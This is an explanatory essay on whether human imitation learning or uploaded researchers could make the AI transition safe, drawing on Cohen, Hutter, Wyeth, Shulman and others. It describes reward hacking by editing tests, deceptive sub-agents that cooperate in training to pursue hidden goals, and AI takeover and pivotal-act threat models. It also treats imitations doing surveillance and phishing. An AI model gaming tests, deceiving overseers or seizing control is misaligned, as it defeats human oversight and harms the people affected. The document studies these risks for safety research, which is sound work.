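# Whether human-level imitation is capable enough to make the AI transition safe

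## What imitation is and what it would have to achieve

Imitation learning trains an AI system to predict and reproduce what a demonstrator does, without rewarding it for results. A human imitation is a system that has learned in this way to act as a particular person or group would. People are interested in human imitations because they worry about the AI transition, the period between today's AI and a world with systems far more capable than humans. Nobody has a dependable way to make such systems pursue what their designers or users intend, which is the problem of alignment. A system that only acts as some decent person would may avoid much of that problem. But the world already has decent people, and they have not made the transition safe, which raises the question of what copies of them would add.

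### A programmer's keystrokes

Suppose a programmer installs software that records every key she presses and whatever is on her screen. After a year the record contains millions of examples, each pairing a context (the screen and the keys so far) with an action (the next key). A neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable parameters, takes in a context and gives every key a probability. If the programmer had typed "for i in range(" and then pressed "l", on her way to "len", the network might have given "l" a probability of 0.3. The training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability, then moves on to the next example. It never checks whether the code works. Once the network predicts well, it can type for itself by picking a key according to its probabilities, taking in the new screen, and picking another. It then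 writes code similar to hers in style and quality. If she misspells a variable name one time in fifty and goes back to correct it, a good imitation does the same.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on a measured result, whether or not a human would have behaved that way. For example, a network writes a program, a computer runs it against a set of tests, and training makes the outputs that passed more probable. After enough rounds, the network may write better code than the programmer it would otherwise imitate. It may also learn to edit the test file or write in the expected answers by hand, because doing so earns the same score. A network imitating an honest programmer would almost never do either. Imitation avoids this risk by giving up the chance to surpass the programmer.

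Today's leading language models, the systems behind the familiar chatbots, have had both kinds of training. They begin as imitators of text, predicting the next word across an enormous body of human writing, and reinforcement learning follows. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners on a tether to a purely predictive "base" model. The tether is a penalty for drifting from the base model's probabilities, so that training maximises, roughly,

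expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ base model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first set of probabilities departs from the second, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The paper's main result is that this tether can fail. Language models are therefore imperfect evidence about pure imitation, and in both directions: reinforcement learning may deserve the credit when one of them solves a hard problem, and the blame when one of them cheats. Even the base model differs from the programmer's imitation in a way that bears on capability. Most published text is finished text, and the dead ends that a keystroke record would preserve never reached the page.

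Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a closer counterpart, FDM-1, which predicts the next key press or mouse movement from screen video. Internet videos seldom come with a record of the keys pressed, so the company first trained a separate model on 40,000 hours of recordings labelled by contractors, then used it to infer the actions in 11 million hours of video. The company says FDM-1 can shape a gear in a 3D design program and find a bug in a mock banking app, but these tasks are some way short of a programmer's job. Meta sought similar data from its own staff. The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*, based on a Reuters report, describes a tool that logs staff activity so that agents can learn office tasks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used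 to track employees*, reported in June that Meta would pause the programme.

Developers can combine recordings of this kind with training that goes beyond imitation. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Feizi and colleagues (2026) trained a computer-use model on expert demonstrations and then improved it further with reinforcement learning. As long as reinforcement learning adds to performance, developers have a reason to use it.

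### Why accept a weaker system

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), published in *AI Magazine*, makes the case for stopping at imitation. It argues that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans would accept human extinction if they did. A system that seized such control and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate well. A good imitator would therefore not cause extinction, just as no human has. The paper contrasts imitators with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, which are trained to be competent regardless of whether they act like humans.

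Most of the paper answers six arguments to the contrary, several of which describe part of the network taking control of the rest. In the best known, a "deceptive" sub-agent inside the network cooperates with the imitation during training so that it can pursue its own goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training such a sub-agent only approves the output of the part that does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the sub-agent. They concede that this argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture.

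Even if they are right about the hijackings, the opening observation that no human has taken over the world is weak evidence about what a person would do given the chance, because no human has had much of one. An imitation that ran a thousand times faster than any person, or in a million copies, would have opportunities that none of its demonstrators had. The safety claim is therefore strongest for imitations that work at human speed and in human numbers, but their usefulness is also the most in doubt.

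For one kind of learner a theorem makes the claim exact. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that keeps many candidate models of its demonstrator and weighs them by how well they have predicted her so far. At each step it consults only the leading candidates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

P(imitator picks action *a*) = min over leading candidates π of π(*a* | history)

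Where the candidates disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. In the paper's toy example, the demonstrator picks restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who quit if it becomes clear that the recommendations no longer fit their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. The theorem shows that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its probability with the imitator acting instead has an upper bound. The guarantee requires that the candidates include the demonstrator's true way of choosing and that she remains available to help.

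The proof does not require the event to be bad, so it applies to solving the alignment problem as well as to extinction.

### The usefulness ceiling

The usefulness ceiling is the claim that an imitator cannot do much better than the people it copies, and so cannot do what safety requires. As an argument it runs:

1. An imitator does about what its demonstrators would do in its place.
2. Humans have not solved alignment, and they have not stopped the development of dangerous AI.
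3. So imitators of humans will not do these things either.

Premises 1 and 2 do not by themselves establish 3. Premise 1 is about what people would do in the imitator's place, while premise 2 is about what a small number of specialists have done, working at human speed over a few decades under pressure from competitors. The conclusion needs the further premise that the imitator's situation is much like theirs, which most replies to the ceiling deny.

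| Reply | Point of attack | What the reply claims |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The step to 3 | One imitation gets through years of work in days |
| Number of copies | The step to 3 | Copies can far outnumber the human researchers in the field |
| Organisation | Premise 1, read as a claim about a group | No demonstrator ever did what the whole group does |
| Best demonstrators | Premise 2, read as a claim about typical people | The very best may be able to do what the field has not |
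| Extra time | The step to 3 | "Have not" may only mean "have not yet" |

Cohen's online post *Just Imitate Humans?* asks whether imitations of people at keyboards could prevent others from making unfriendly AI. Its two grounds for optimism are that the imitations could be fast and numerous. Wyeth's *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* relies only on speed. It argues that a faithful simulation of a human will run faster as hardware improves, and will at some point be a superhuman alignment researcher whom people have reason to trust. The 2021 theorem is compatible with this. It compares the imitator with a demonstrator who takes the same number of steps, however many that is, and a demonstrator with ten thousand years' worth of steps might well do things that no real one has done. But faster imitations would not speed up laboratory experiments or parliaments.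 Copies of one person also share her blind spots, so the thousandth may add much less than the second.

The reply from organisation is called amplification, which means combining many copies of a weaker agent into an organisation that can do more than any one copy. Even if Premise 1 is true of every member, we may be able to infer little from this about what the whole organisation can do. No single employee of an aircraft manufacturer could build an aircraft, for example, but the company can. It is a separate question whether research can be divided up the way manufacturing can.

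Choosing the best demonstrators seems the weakest reply on its own, because the best people already exist and premise 2 is true of them too. It is stronger when combined with the other replies, because the field has only one of each leading researcher and imitation might supply a great many.

To use extra time well, an imitation would need continual learning, a lasting growth in understanding through work over weeks or years. This is how people make good use of a long career. An imitation whose parameters stay frozen after training might work for a thousand years without being able to build on what it did in the first. Premise 1 may be too generous for the same reason, since a system can match a programmer's every keystroke for an afternoon and still lose track of a project that she would have finished.

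### Three standards of success

Safety alone is easy to achieve. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as examples of a perfectly safe "AI". Neither makes anyone else's AI less dangerous. How much more an imitation must achieve, and how much its human-level ceiling matters, depend on which of three standards one applies.

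The goal that requires the largest effect on the world is a pivotal act, an action that ends the danger of someone else building a catastrophic AI, for example by making such projects impossible. Arbital uses "pivotal" more widely, to include events that drastically improve the odds that a superintelligence will be good, say from 10% to 90%, without ending the danger. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes Yudkowsky denying that anything weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act, but this is disputed. The human failure that premise 2 describes here is arguably due more to a lack of agreement and manpower than to a lack of intellect. For example, people already know how to inspect a data centre, and imitations could supply thousands of inspectors, though not the authority to let them in.

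Alignment is nearly the reverse case. A solution requires no power over anybody and could be developed in isolation, but nobody knows how to produce one, and more labour helps only if a large amount of human-level thinking can solve the problem. Some proposals start with a smaller goal, an alignment MVP ("minimum viable product"), which is an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts. Its work would contribute to a successor, a more capable system that the imitations help to build or approve. At some point, called the handoff, people stop relying on their own checks and trust AI systems to build and judge successors. Even a complete solution to alignment would not restrain a developer who chose not to use it.

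The third standard is to hold the position until a better solution is ready. Human-level imitations would do the work that keeps things from going wrong, such as guarding computer systems or reviewing what other AI produces. The ceiling is weakest here because premise 2 has no counterpart. People have held the position so far, in the sense that no AI has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale at issue. But they did so against weaker systems than those to come, and holding the position is only worthwhile if a better solution follows. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* also raised the concern that dangerous AI may arrive first, because it may need a much less exact model of human beings than a safe imitation does.

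One of Arbital's examples shows how widely the verdicts can differ. Suppose that a limited AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as uploads, computer emulations of particular human brains, at 10,000 times normal speed. An upload is the limiting case of exact imitation, so premise 1 is about as true of it as it could be. In a calendar year the fifty would have 10,000 years each, or half a million researcher-years in total. Arbital counts the event as pivotal in its wider sense, because it changes what decides the outcome. The event is not pivotal in the narrower sense, because nothing has yet stopped anyone outside from building a catastrophic AI. The researchers would still have to solve alignment, and might not. They would also have done nothing towards holding the position until they used some of that time to defend the outside world.

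## Uploaded researchers run fast and in large numbers

Arbital's fifty scanned researchers are close to the best case for human imitation. If exact copies of careful people could not make the AI transition safe, cruder imitations presumably could not either. Any success would have to come from the copies' speed or number, because they would otherwise be no more capable than the researchers we already have.

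Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe how someone might make an upload. Technicians would scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. The roadmap distinguishes this from a simulation. Suppose that x(t) is the state of a brain at time t. A rule f takes that state and the current input I and gives the next state, while a rule g turns the state into an output O:

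x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs from the same inputs and starting state, and emulates the brain if it also follows the same internal rule. Brains are probably chaotic, so no upload would do exactly what the original would have done. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that an upload act within the range expected of the original, given the same noise.

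A network that learned a programmer's keystrokes simulates her rather than emulating her. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asks about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters a great deal for research, which mostly involves situations nobody has recorded before.

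Sandberg and Bostrom also suggest that one could emulate a brain without understanding how it works as a whole. A complete low-level description of the brain and the local rules for how its parts change from moment to moment might be enough. If so, people could build a human-level thinker without knowing what makes humans intelligent.

### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for nearly forty years. But a wiring diagram does not show how each neuron responds to its inputs, and according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the best recordings of neural activity cover only about half of the worm's neurons. Mapping has gone better than recording. Zanichelli and colleagues report several complete maps of the adult fruit fly brain. They also report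 that the cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

The closest thing to a model of a whole human brain comes from Fudan University in China. As Schons describes it, a team there simulated 86 billion simplified neurons in 2024 on 14,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran 120 times slower than a real brain. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan much too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real one has. Even this simplified model would have to run 12,000 times faster to reach 100 times human speed.

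*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical online memo from 2026, quotes an optimistic estimate by Schons that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s, give or take 20 to 50 years. Experts who contributed to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) doubted that emulations would come soon. They thought emulations, if they came at all, would probably arrive in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

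Even these dates may be too early for an emulation that can work as a researcher. According to the memo, most existing models leave out plasticity, the way experience changes the connections between neurons. An emulation without it could process information and perhaps behave plausibly for a few minutes, but could not form new memories. Measuring how connections change over days is difficult because current high-resolution methods destroy the tissue they image. The memo's author expects small errors in modelling plasticity to act like a drug taken for a long time, leaving a recognisable person who learns differently or has a different temperament. The best case therefore assumes that the emulation accurately copies how a person changes, as well as her state on the day of the scan.

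### What copying adds to a researcher

If neuroscientists clear all these hurdles, the resulting workers would have advantages over people besides speed, as Shulman (2010) explains in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. People are tired or bored for much of the day and asleep for a third of it. The owner of an upload could save its state when it was working best, then start a fresh copy from that state for every short task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For longer jobs, the owner could save a copy again after it had learned what the task required.

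Training could also improve much faster. Someone with a million copies of one student could try many teaching methods at once, find out which worked best, and start the next round from the most successful copy. This would mean deleting most of the other copies, so the approach depends on workers who accept deletion. Shulman uses the word "superorganism" for a group of uploads whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He expects such groups to outcompete uploads that want to survive as individuals.

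Shared aims might make a large research group easier to run. Copies of one person start out with the same loyalties, which an employer could test at length before making more copies. If each copy were reset to a saved state after a limited time, the copies' values would have little chance to drift apart. Two rival countries might even use uploads to enforce a treaty. Each would send trusted copies to joint inspection teams and reset them regularly so that they could not carry home military secrets. Shulman adds that a permanent totalitarian state could use the same techniques to staff its police.

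Resetting uploads is a particular problem for research because it erases whatever they learned after the save. A mathematician who is reset to the same saved state every Monday can do a great deal of routine work, but she can develop a theory over ten years only through the notes she leaves for her replacement. A laboratory would have to choose between resetting its uploads to keep their aims stable and letting them run on so that their understanding grows.

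Shulman's argument about the number of copies relies on Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about emulated workers since the 1990s. As long as an upload earns more than its hardware costs, someone can profit by making another, so the population grows until wages fall to about the cost of running a copy. In Hanson's models, such an economy could double in size every few weeks or less. Skilled minds would be plentiful, but Hanson's argument applies to all profitable work, including the development of dangerous AI, and careful alignment researchers would have to compete with everyone else for hardware. Their share of the work could stay as small as it is among humans, or shrink.

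### A thousand copies for one month

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), Wyeth hopes to speed up alignment research about a hundredfold, a round number given without a derivation. If a laboratory ran 1,000 uploads at this speed for one calendar month, each would live through 100 months, or a little over eight years, and together they would do about 8,300 researcher-years of work. The total falls quickly under less generous assumptions about how research works.

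| Assumptions | Calculation | Equivalent years of work by one researcher |
|---|---|---|
| All work counts in full | 1,000 × 100 ÷ 12 | about 8,300 |
| Parallel effort counts only as its square root | √1,000 × 100 ÷ 12 | about 260 |
| In addition, half of research time goes on experiments that do not speed up | √1,000 × 1.98 ÷ 12 | about 5 |

The square root accounts for the losses when many people work on one problem. They repeat each other's work and wait for each other's results, and some questions cannot be asked until earlier ones are answered. Growth economists treat national research similarly. In a model Charles Jones published in 1995, the number of researchers is raised to a power λ, which equals 1 if nobody duplicates work and is lower if people do. The square root is the case λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.75, the month would be worth about 1,500 years, and with λ = 0.25, about 47 years.

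It is hard to say which value of λ would suit uploads. Shulman's reasons for expecting them to coordinate well support a higher λ than for people, but the blind spots shared by copies of one person support a lower one. Copying fifty researchers twenty times each might help, though the resulting thousand uploads would still be less varied than a thousand human researchers.

The drop from 8,300 to 260 makes the penalty look worse than it is, because the penalty applies to people too. By the same rule, 1,000 ordinary researchers achieve in a year what one would achieve in about 32 years. The uploads' month is therefore worth a little over eight years of work by a human field of the same size, with or without the square root. The penalty removes much of the value of adding researchers but not of speeding them up, because a single fast researcher can use each result before starting on the next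 question.

Experiments are a more serious problem because they limit speed itself. If they take up a share e of research time at human speed, and thinking becomes s times faster, the researcher as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (e + (1 − e)/s)

Suppose a project takes a human one year of thinking and one year of running experiments. At 100 times human speed, the thinking takes less than four days but the experiments still take a year, so the project goes only 1.98 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed. Under this assumption, the uploads' month of work equals only about two months of work by a human field of the same size.

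Experiments may not take half of the time, as assumed here. If the share were 10%, researchers would be about nine times faster overall, and the month would be worth about 24 years of one researcher's work. If it were 1%, they would be about 50 times faster, and the month would be worth about 130 years. Purely mathematical work on alignment might come close to the low end. Work on large AI systems probably would not, because training and testing them takes computer time, which does not shrink when researchers think faster. To someone thinking 100 times faster than a human, a twelve-hour training run would seem to last fifty days. The formula also assumes that researchers do nothing useful while waiting, which is too pessimistic for anyone with several projects. It further assumes that the experiments stay the same, though a researcher with months to plan might design fewer and better ones.

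The memo's example of such a bottleneck is brain emulation itself. If superintelligent AI did the intellectual work, the memo estimates, human emulation would take about six months at the very best, and more plausibly over a year. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before each batch of experiments, and researchers would want to test the procedure on mice before they scanned a human. Without such AI, the memo expects the work to take until the mid-2040s at the earliest, so very fast thought, together with a great deal of money and equipment, might shorten the project by a factor of ten or twenty. That is far below 100 but well above the factor of two in the table. Schons, quoted in the memo, is more doubtful about how much AI would speed up the work, because it involves dozens of steps that depend on one another.

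### What the hardware would allow

Rough estimates of the hardware needed are much less favourable to running 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates, with help from the language model Claude, that a detailed emulation running in real time would need between 10,000 and 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At the central figure of 20,000 chips, 1,000 real-time uploads would take up half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026, according to the forecast the memo uses. They would cost about $40 million an hour to run, or about $29 billion for the month.

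Speed has a different limit, which is the time chips need to communicate. The model must update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, each step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for communication. At 100 times, each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network. The author concludes that uploads could run at up to about five times human speed.

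At the end of 2026, 1% of the world's AI computing power would run about 20 uploads. In a month at five times human speed, they would do 8.3 researcher-years of work, a thousandth of the original total. The figure falls to 1.9 years if we count only the square root of the number of uploads, and to 0.6 if half of the work is also experiments that run at normal speed. By the memo's figures, the same chips could run more than 20,000 copies of a leading AI model.

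These limits apply to a model that computes the activity of every synapse. A neural network trained to reproduce an upload's behaviour might run much faster and need much less computing, since one estimate cited in the memo is that the brain's cognitive work takes about a thousandth of the computing that detailed simulation requires. The memo's author thinks that a network could probably learn what a person will do in the next few seconds with a reasonable amount of computing, but is much less confident that it could learn how the person's thoughts develop over months or years. Such a network would also no longer be an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, so people may have to give up the exactness that made uploads the best case in order to get the speed that makes them attractive.

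### Two dangerous transitions

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, raised a different objection in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that superintelligent AI would still follow if uploads came first, so the world would go through two dangerous transitions, one to a society with uploads and another to superintelligent AI. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, accepts that uploads are not a stable stopping point, because if human researchers can design AGI, simulated ones can design it sooner.

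An extra transition is worth the risk only if it makes the later one sufficiently safer. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to superintelligence carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and that the arrival of uploads carries a 10% risk. Creating uploads first is then safer only if it reduces the later risk from superintelligence to below about 22%, so that the chance of getting through both transitions exceeds the 70% chance on the direct route. An intermediate step could reduce the total risk by more if the direct route is more dangerous.

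Salamon thinks uploads would probably improve the odds of a safe transition, mainly because they could do more with a given lead time. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in developing the atomic bomb. If the leader in AI had a similar lead and could run many uploads at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of subjective time to make the next, more dangerous transition safe. Salamon also expects that uploads would find it easier to keep track of the AI systems they study, because computers don't seem to get faster to a researcher who speeds up along with them.

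How much the leader gains depends on what the rival does. The 4,000 subjective years still take four calendar years, and if the rival also obtains uploads after one year, only the first 1,000 subjective years are free of competition from equally fast thinkers. The leader must also use its time for safety, though competition might tempt it to build the next system sooner. The slower computers that help with oversight also hold up experiments in the arithmetic above. Uploads could spend nearly all of the 4,000 years on pure thought, but their experiments would still have to fit into the four calendar years.

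This whole reply also depends on uploads arriving before AGI. Salamon says she is least certain about this part, because progress in hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished upload would be very helpful, but a research programme that got only part of the way would mostly help people build more capable AI. If AGI comes first, as the experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* thought likely, uploads could help with the transition to superintelligence only if that transition were slow or somebody delayed it.

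### Wyeth's route and its growing cost

Wyeth's plan would avoid the wait for brain scanning by building an upload gradually through imitation learning. A system would learn to predict what one person will do, using recordings from her brain and body. If the recordings were up to date, the system could detect a choice she had already made, so its trainers would give it older and older brain data until it had to work out the choice for itself. The plan is to train the system from scratch, because a large existing AI model might be much more capable than the person it was meant to copy. Wyeth hopes that predicting a person perfectly will eventually require a system that works the way she does.

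If this succeeded, the hardware limits on detailed emulation might not apply, since nobody would be computing individual synapses. But the learned copy would have to keep acting like the person in situations unlike its training, a problem that scanning avoids in principle. Wyeth regards this as a hard but fairly ordinary machine learning problem. A commenter on the post found Wyeth's optimism surprising, given how long machine learning has struggled with unfamiliar situations. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, disputes that imitation could capture a person's ability to keep learning.

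Wyeth concedes that even a perfect imitation would fall behind its competitors, and calls the capability that developers give up for safety an "alignment tax". If the tax were a constant factor, with an imitation needing, say, ten times the computing power of an unsafe system to do the same work, people might accept it and run their trusted copies on more hardware. Wyeth suspects that the gap would widen instead, because human brains are probably inefficient and did not evolve to redesign themselves, whereas developers can keep improving systems trained by reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in research speed would then be a temporary advantage, and the uploads would have to turn it into something lasting before less cautious developers overtook them.

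Wyeth sees two ways to do that. Governments could pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research while uploads worked on alignment at high speed, or the uploads could learn to improve themselves without changing their goals. Self-improvement would require solving what Wyeth calls the tiling problem, the question of how an agent can build a more capable successor that keeps its goals and can do the same in turn. Uploads could safely write ordinary software tools they understood, but Wyeth doubts that tools alone would reduce the tax by much.

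Improving a brain directly looks difficult. Salamon compares its design to tangled computer code and warns that an edited brain could quickly become inhuman. Shulman expects most experimental changes to leave uploads impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. A group willing to delete the failures could build on the successes. This could plausibly produce faster workers, but it is a less reliable way to find ones with the same aims, because it is much easier to test productivity than to test what someone will want after a thousand further changes.

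Another commenter asked Wyeth what would happen if one company used only uploads while a rival built minds from scratch, with a working memory of a million items instead of the human seven or so. Wyeth replied that regulation might stop the rival, that uploads might learn to improve themselves with almost no loss of capability, or that a small team of early uploads might perform a pivotal act. Such regulation would amount to a pause, and that kind of self-improvement requires solving the tiling problem, which is unsolved. A pivotal act might work sooner, but it would require power over other developers, which fast thinking does not provide.

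The sceptical memo's author and Wyeth disagree about almost everything else, but both think uploads are more promising if governments first halt dangerous AI development. The memo's author gives about a 1% chance that both uploads would be useful and the world would agree on such a halt. Wyeth would welcome a long pause but doubts it is achievable, because enforcement becomes harder as computing gets cheaper. By the arithmetic above, a one-year pause with 1,000 uploads running at 100 times human speed would be worth about 3,200 years of one researcher's work if alignment needed no experiments, and about 60 years if experiments took up half of the time.

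## A workforce of imitated humans that polices dangerous AI

Salamon and Wyeth would use uploads mainly for research. Michael Cohen, who later co-wrote the 2021 theorem about an imitator that asks for help, considered a more direct use for imitations. In his 2019 post *Just Imitate Humans?*, he asked whether imitations of people at computers could form a "singleton", a single authority able to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI, or could at least make worldwide coordination and policing possible. The imitations would learn from keyboard records, so nobody would need to scan a brain. The post is short, and most of the detail comes from a long exchange in the comments with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety.

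### Households at a keyboard

Cohen would put a group of people in a house with a computer and show them images, videos and audio files. Whatever they typed would count as an action, and whatever they saw between actions as an observation. They could discuss what to do and take turns at the keyboard so everyone had time off. Cohen wanted happy people who earnestly tried to follow instructions. A predictor would then learn to imitate the household as a whole.

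In the original version, the operators eventually pick the most probable model of the household and stop training it. The frozen model is cheap to run because the computer no longer has to keep track of the alternatives. During the exchange with Wei Dai, Cohen worked out a second version that never stops learning. He named it HSIFAUH, for "Humans Stepping In For An Uncertain HSIFAUH". Like the imitator in the 2021 paper, it weighs many candidate models, but it decides when to ask by working out how much it would expect to learn from letting the real people choose. This quantity can be written as

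expected information gain = Σ wᵢ × KL(πᵢ ‖ mixture)

where wᵢ is the weight of candidate i, πᵢ is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible next actions, and the mixture is the weighted average of all the candidates. If the gain is above a threshold ε, the people choose. Otherwise the predictor picks an action according to the mixture.

Suppose the imitation has to decide whether to report a suspicious file, and two candidates have equal weight. One gives a 90% chance that the household would report it, and the other gives 10%. Asking the household would gain an expected 0.53 bits of information, which is large, so the imitation asks. If both candidates gave 50%, the household's answer could not help tell them apart, so the expected gain would be zero and the imitation would choose at random without asking. HSIFAUH therefore asks when it is unsure about the household, even if the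 household itself would be quite sure, and doesn't ask just because the household might make either choice.

The rule also limits how much the imitation can differ from the people it copies. No term in the sum can be negative, so the term for the true model of the household must be below ε whenever the imitation acts alone. If the true model has weight w, the divergence between the household and its imitation is then less than ε/w. If ε is 0.01 bits and w is 0.2, the divergence is less than 0.05 bits. The limit is weak early on, when the true model may have very little weight.

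Cohen would combine the records of many households and put each household's number in front of its observations. The predictor could then learn about people in general from all the records, while the operators still decided whom to imitate. To get household 2's response to a new question, they would put a 2 in front of the question.

The jobs he had in mind include monitoring computers and people, writing code, hacking, making money, managing other imitations and reporting to their bosses. They also include skilled phishing, such as posing as a publisher to trick an author into downloading a file that secretly runs code. People already do all of these things, so no single imitation would need to be more capable than a human.

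Cohen's list at first included learning new skills from a textbook, but he withdrew this after a question from Wei Dai. If the imitation runs much faster than the household, the real people will not have seen most of its recent work when they step in. Cohen suggested that they could review the last hundred or so actions and read any notes the imitation had left. But he agreed that a perfect imitation of people in this position would act like someone who forgets everything between steps and has to rely on her notes. He still thought it could do the other jobs competently, partly because a single action could be a large piece of a program. This seems reasonable for checking a log or a video, where each case can be judged separately, but much less so for a months-long investigation of a secret AI project. A frozen imitation would avoid this problem, but it would have nobody to ask when it met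 something new.

### From ten copies to seven billion

When Wei Dai asked how many imitations the plan would take, Cohen was "pretty sure" that 7 billion would be enough. He got that figure by assigning everyone in the world a personal monitor, which he expected to be the most expensive part of keeping order. He thought the figure was about ten times higher than necessary, since one monitor could realistically watch about ten people. He also found it plausible that further discussion would convince him that 1,000 imitations were enough, or that ten could earn the money to buy computing power for many more, but he was not ready to defend any number low enough to make the plan obviously workable.

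All of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 could run about 2 million copies of a leading AI model, based on figures in the sceptical memo on brain emulation.

| Number of imitations | What they would do | Compared with 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Earn money to buy more computing power | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | Cohen's more hopeful guess for the whole job | 0.05% |
| 700 million | Watch everyone, ten people each | 350 times as many |
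| 7 billion | Watch everyone, one person each | 3,500 times as many |

A good human imitation might need more or less computing than one of today's models, and it might work faster than a person. But even if every copy did the work of ten people, the world's AI chips would provide the equivalent of only 20 million human workers. Watching everyone would take 35 times that many if each worker watched ten people.

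The police might not have to watch everyone, though. If only 200,000 people have access to enough chips to build something dangerous, 20,000 imitations could watch ten people each, using about 1% of the world's AI computing power. With fewer imitations, it would also be easier to provide real people to step in. In one of Cohen's examples, people take over one action in a thousand. At that rate, 20,000 imitations working at human speed would keep about 20 people busy around the clock, or 2,000 people if the imitations worked 100 times faster. Seven billion imitations would need 7 million people at human speed, or 700 million at the faster speed. Cohen expected the need for human help to fall as the predictor learned, and many imitations would presumably have the same questions.

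Growth from a small start is hard to assess because Cohen gave no growth rate and instead referred Wei Dai to Robin Hanson's work. Ten imitations would have to double about seven times to pass 1,000, and about 26 times to reach 700 million. But after fewer than 18 doublings, they would be using all the world's AI chips. From then on, they could multiply only as fast as factories made new chips or engineers found ways to run each imitation on fewer chips.

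### Whether dangerous AI would come first

Wei Dai's main objection is that someone will probably build a dangerous AI before anyone builds a safe imitation. To be safe, an imitation has to copy people accurately, including their values. A dangerous AI needs a much less accurate model of people, and might need to know little more about their values than that they would oppose its plans. It can also focus on what matters for its goal, whereas an imitation has to learn people's irrelevant habits too, such as how an image might remind someone of an old memory and affect what she types. A safe imitation therefore has to meet narrower requirements and needs more specialised data. Wei Dai gave the example of multiplayer video games, where reinforcement learning tends to reach human level before imitation does.

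Cohen accepted that reinforcement learning needs less data and intelligence than imitation for chess, and somewhat less for driving. He thought taking over the world was different because it requires a good model of how people reason strategically and how they might be fooled. He added that a reinforcement learner would have to predict the results of many plans it never carries out, while an imitator only has to predict a few people in the situations they actually meet. He replied that the video game programs usually play against opponents much like themselves, so they get a model of the other players with almost no extra learning. Wei Dai granted the point about strategic reasoning for the sake of argument, but still thought an AI might find a way to kill everyone without a very good model of how people reason strategically.

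Whether Cohen's next argument works depends on who is right about this. He supposed that a cautious team has f times as much computing power as the nearest reckless team. Both have to learn to predict people, which takes h steps of training. The reckless team then needs d further steps before its system can take over the world. At first Cohen thought his argument required d to be much smaller than h. When Wei Dai asked why, Cohen withdrew this and said d only had to be greater than zero. The reckless team would then take at least f times as long to reach a takeover as the cautious team took to reach an imitation.

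Suppose instead that the dangerous system needs q times as much training as the safe imitation. The cautious team finishes first only if

f × q > 1

Cohen's assumptions make q slightly greater than 1, so any lead in computing power is enough. With ten times its rival's computing power, a cautious team that needs one year for its imitation would finish at least nine years before the rival. If Wei Dai is right, q is less than 1 and may be much less. With q = 1/20, the same rival would finish in six months, before the cautious team.

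The history of language models gives each of them some support. Models learned to imitate text first, as one would expect if modelling people is an early step towards general ability. But developers added reinforcement learning long before the models could imitate any particular person well enough to do her job, so accurate imitation didn't have to come first, at least for commercially valuable work.

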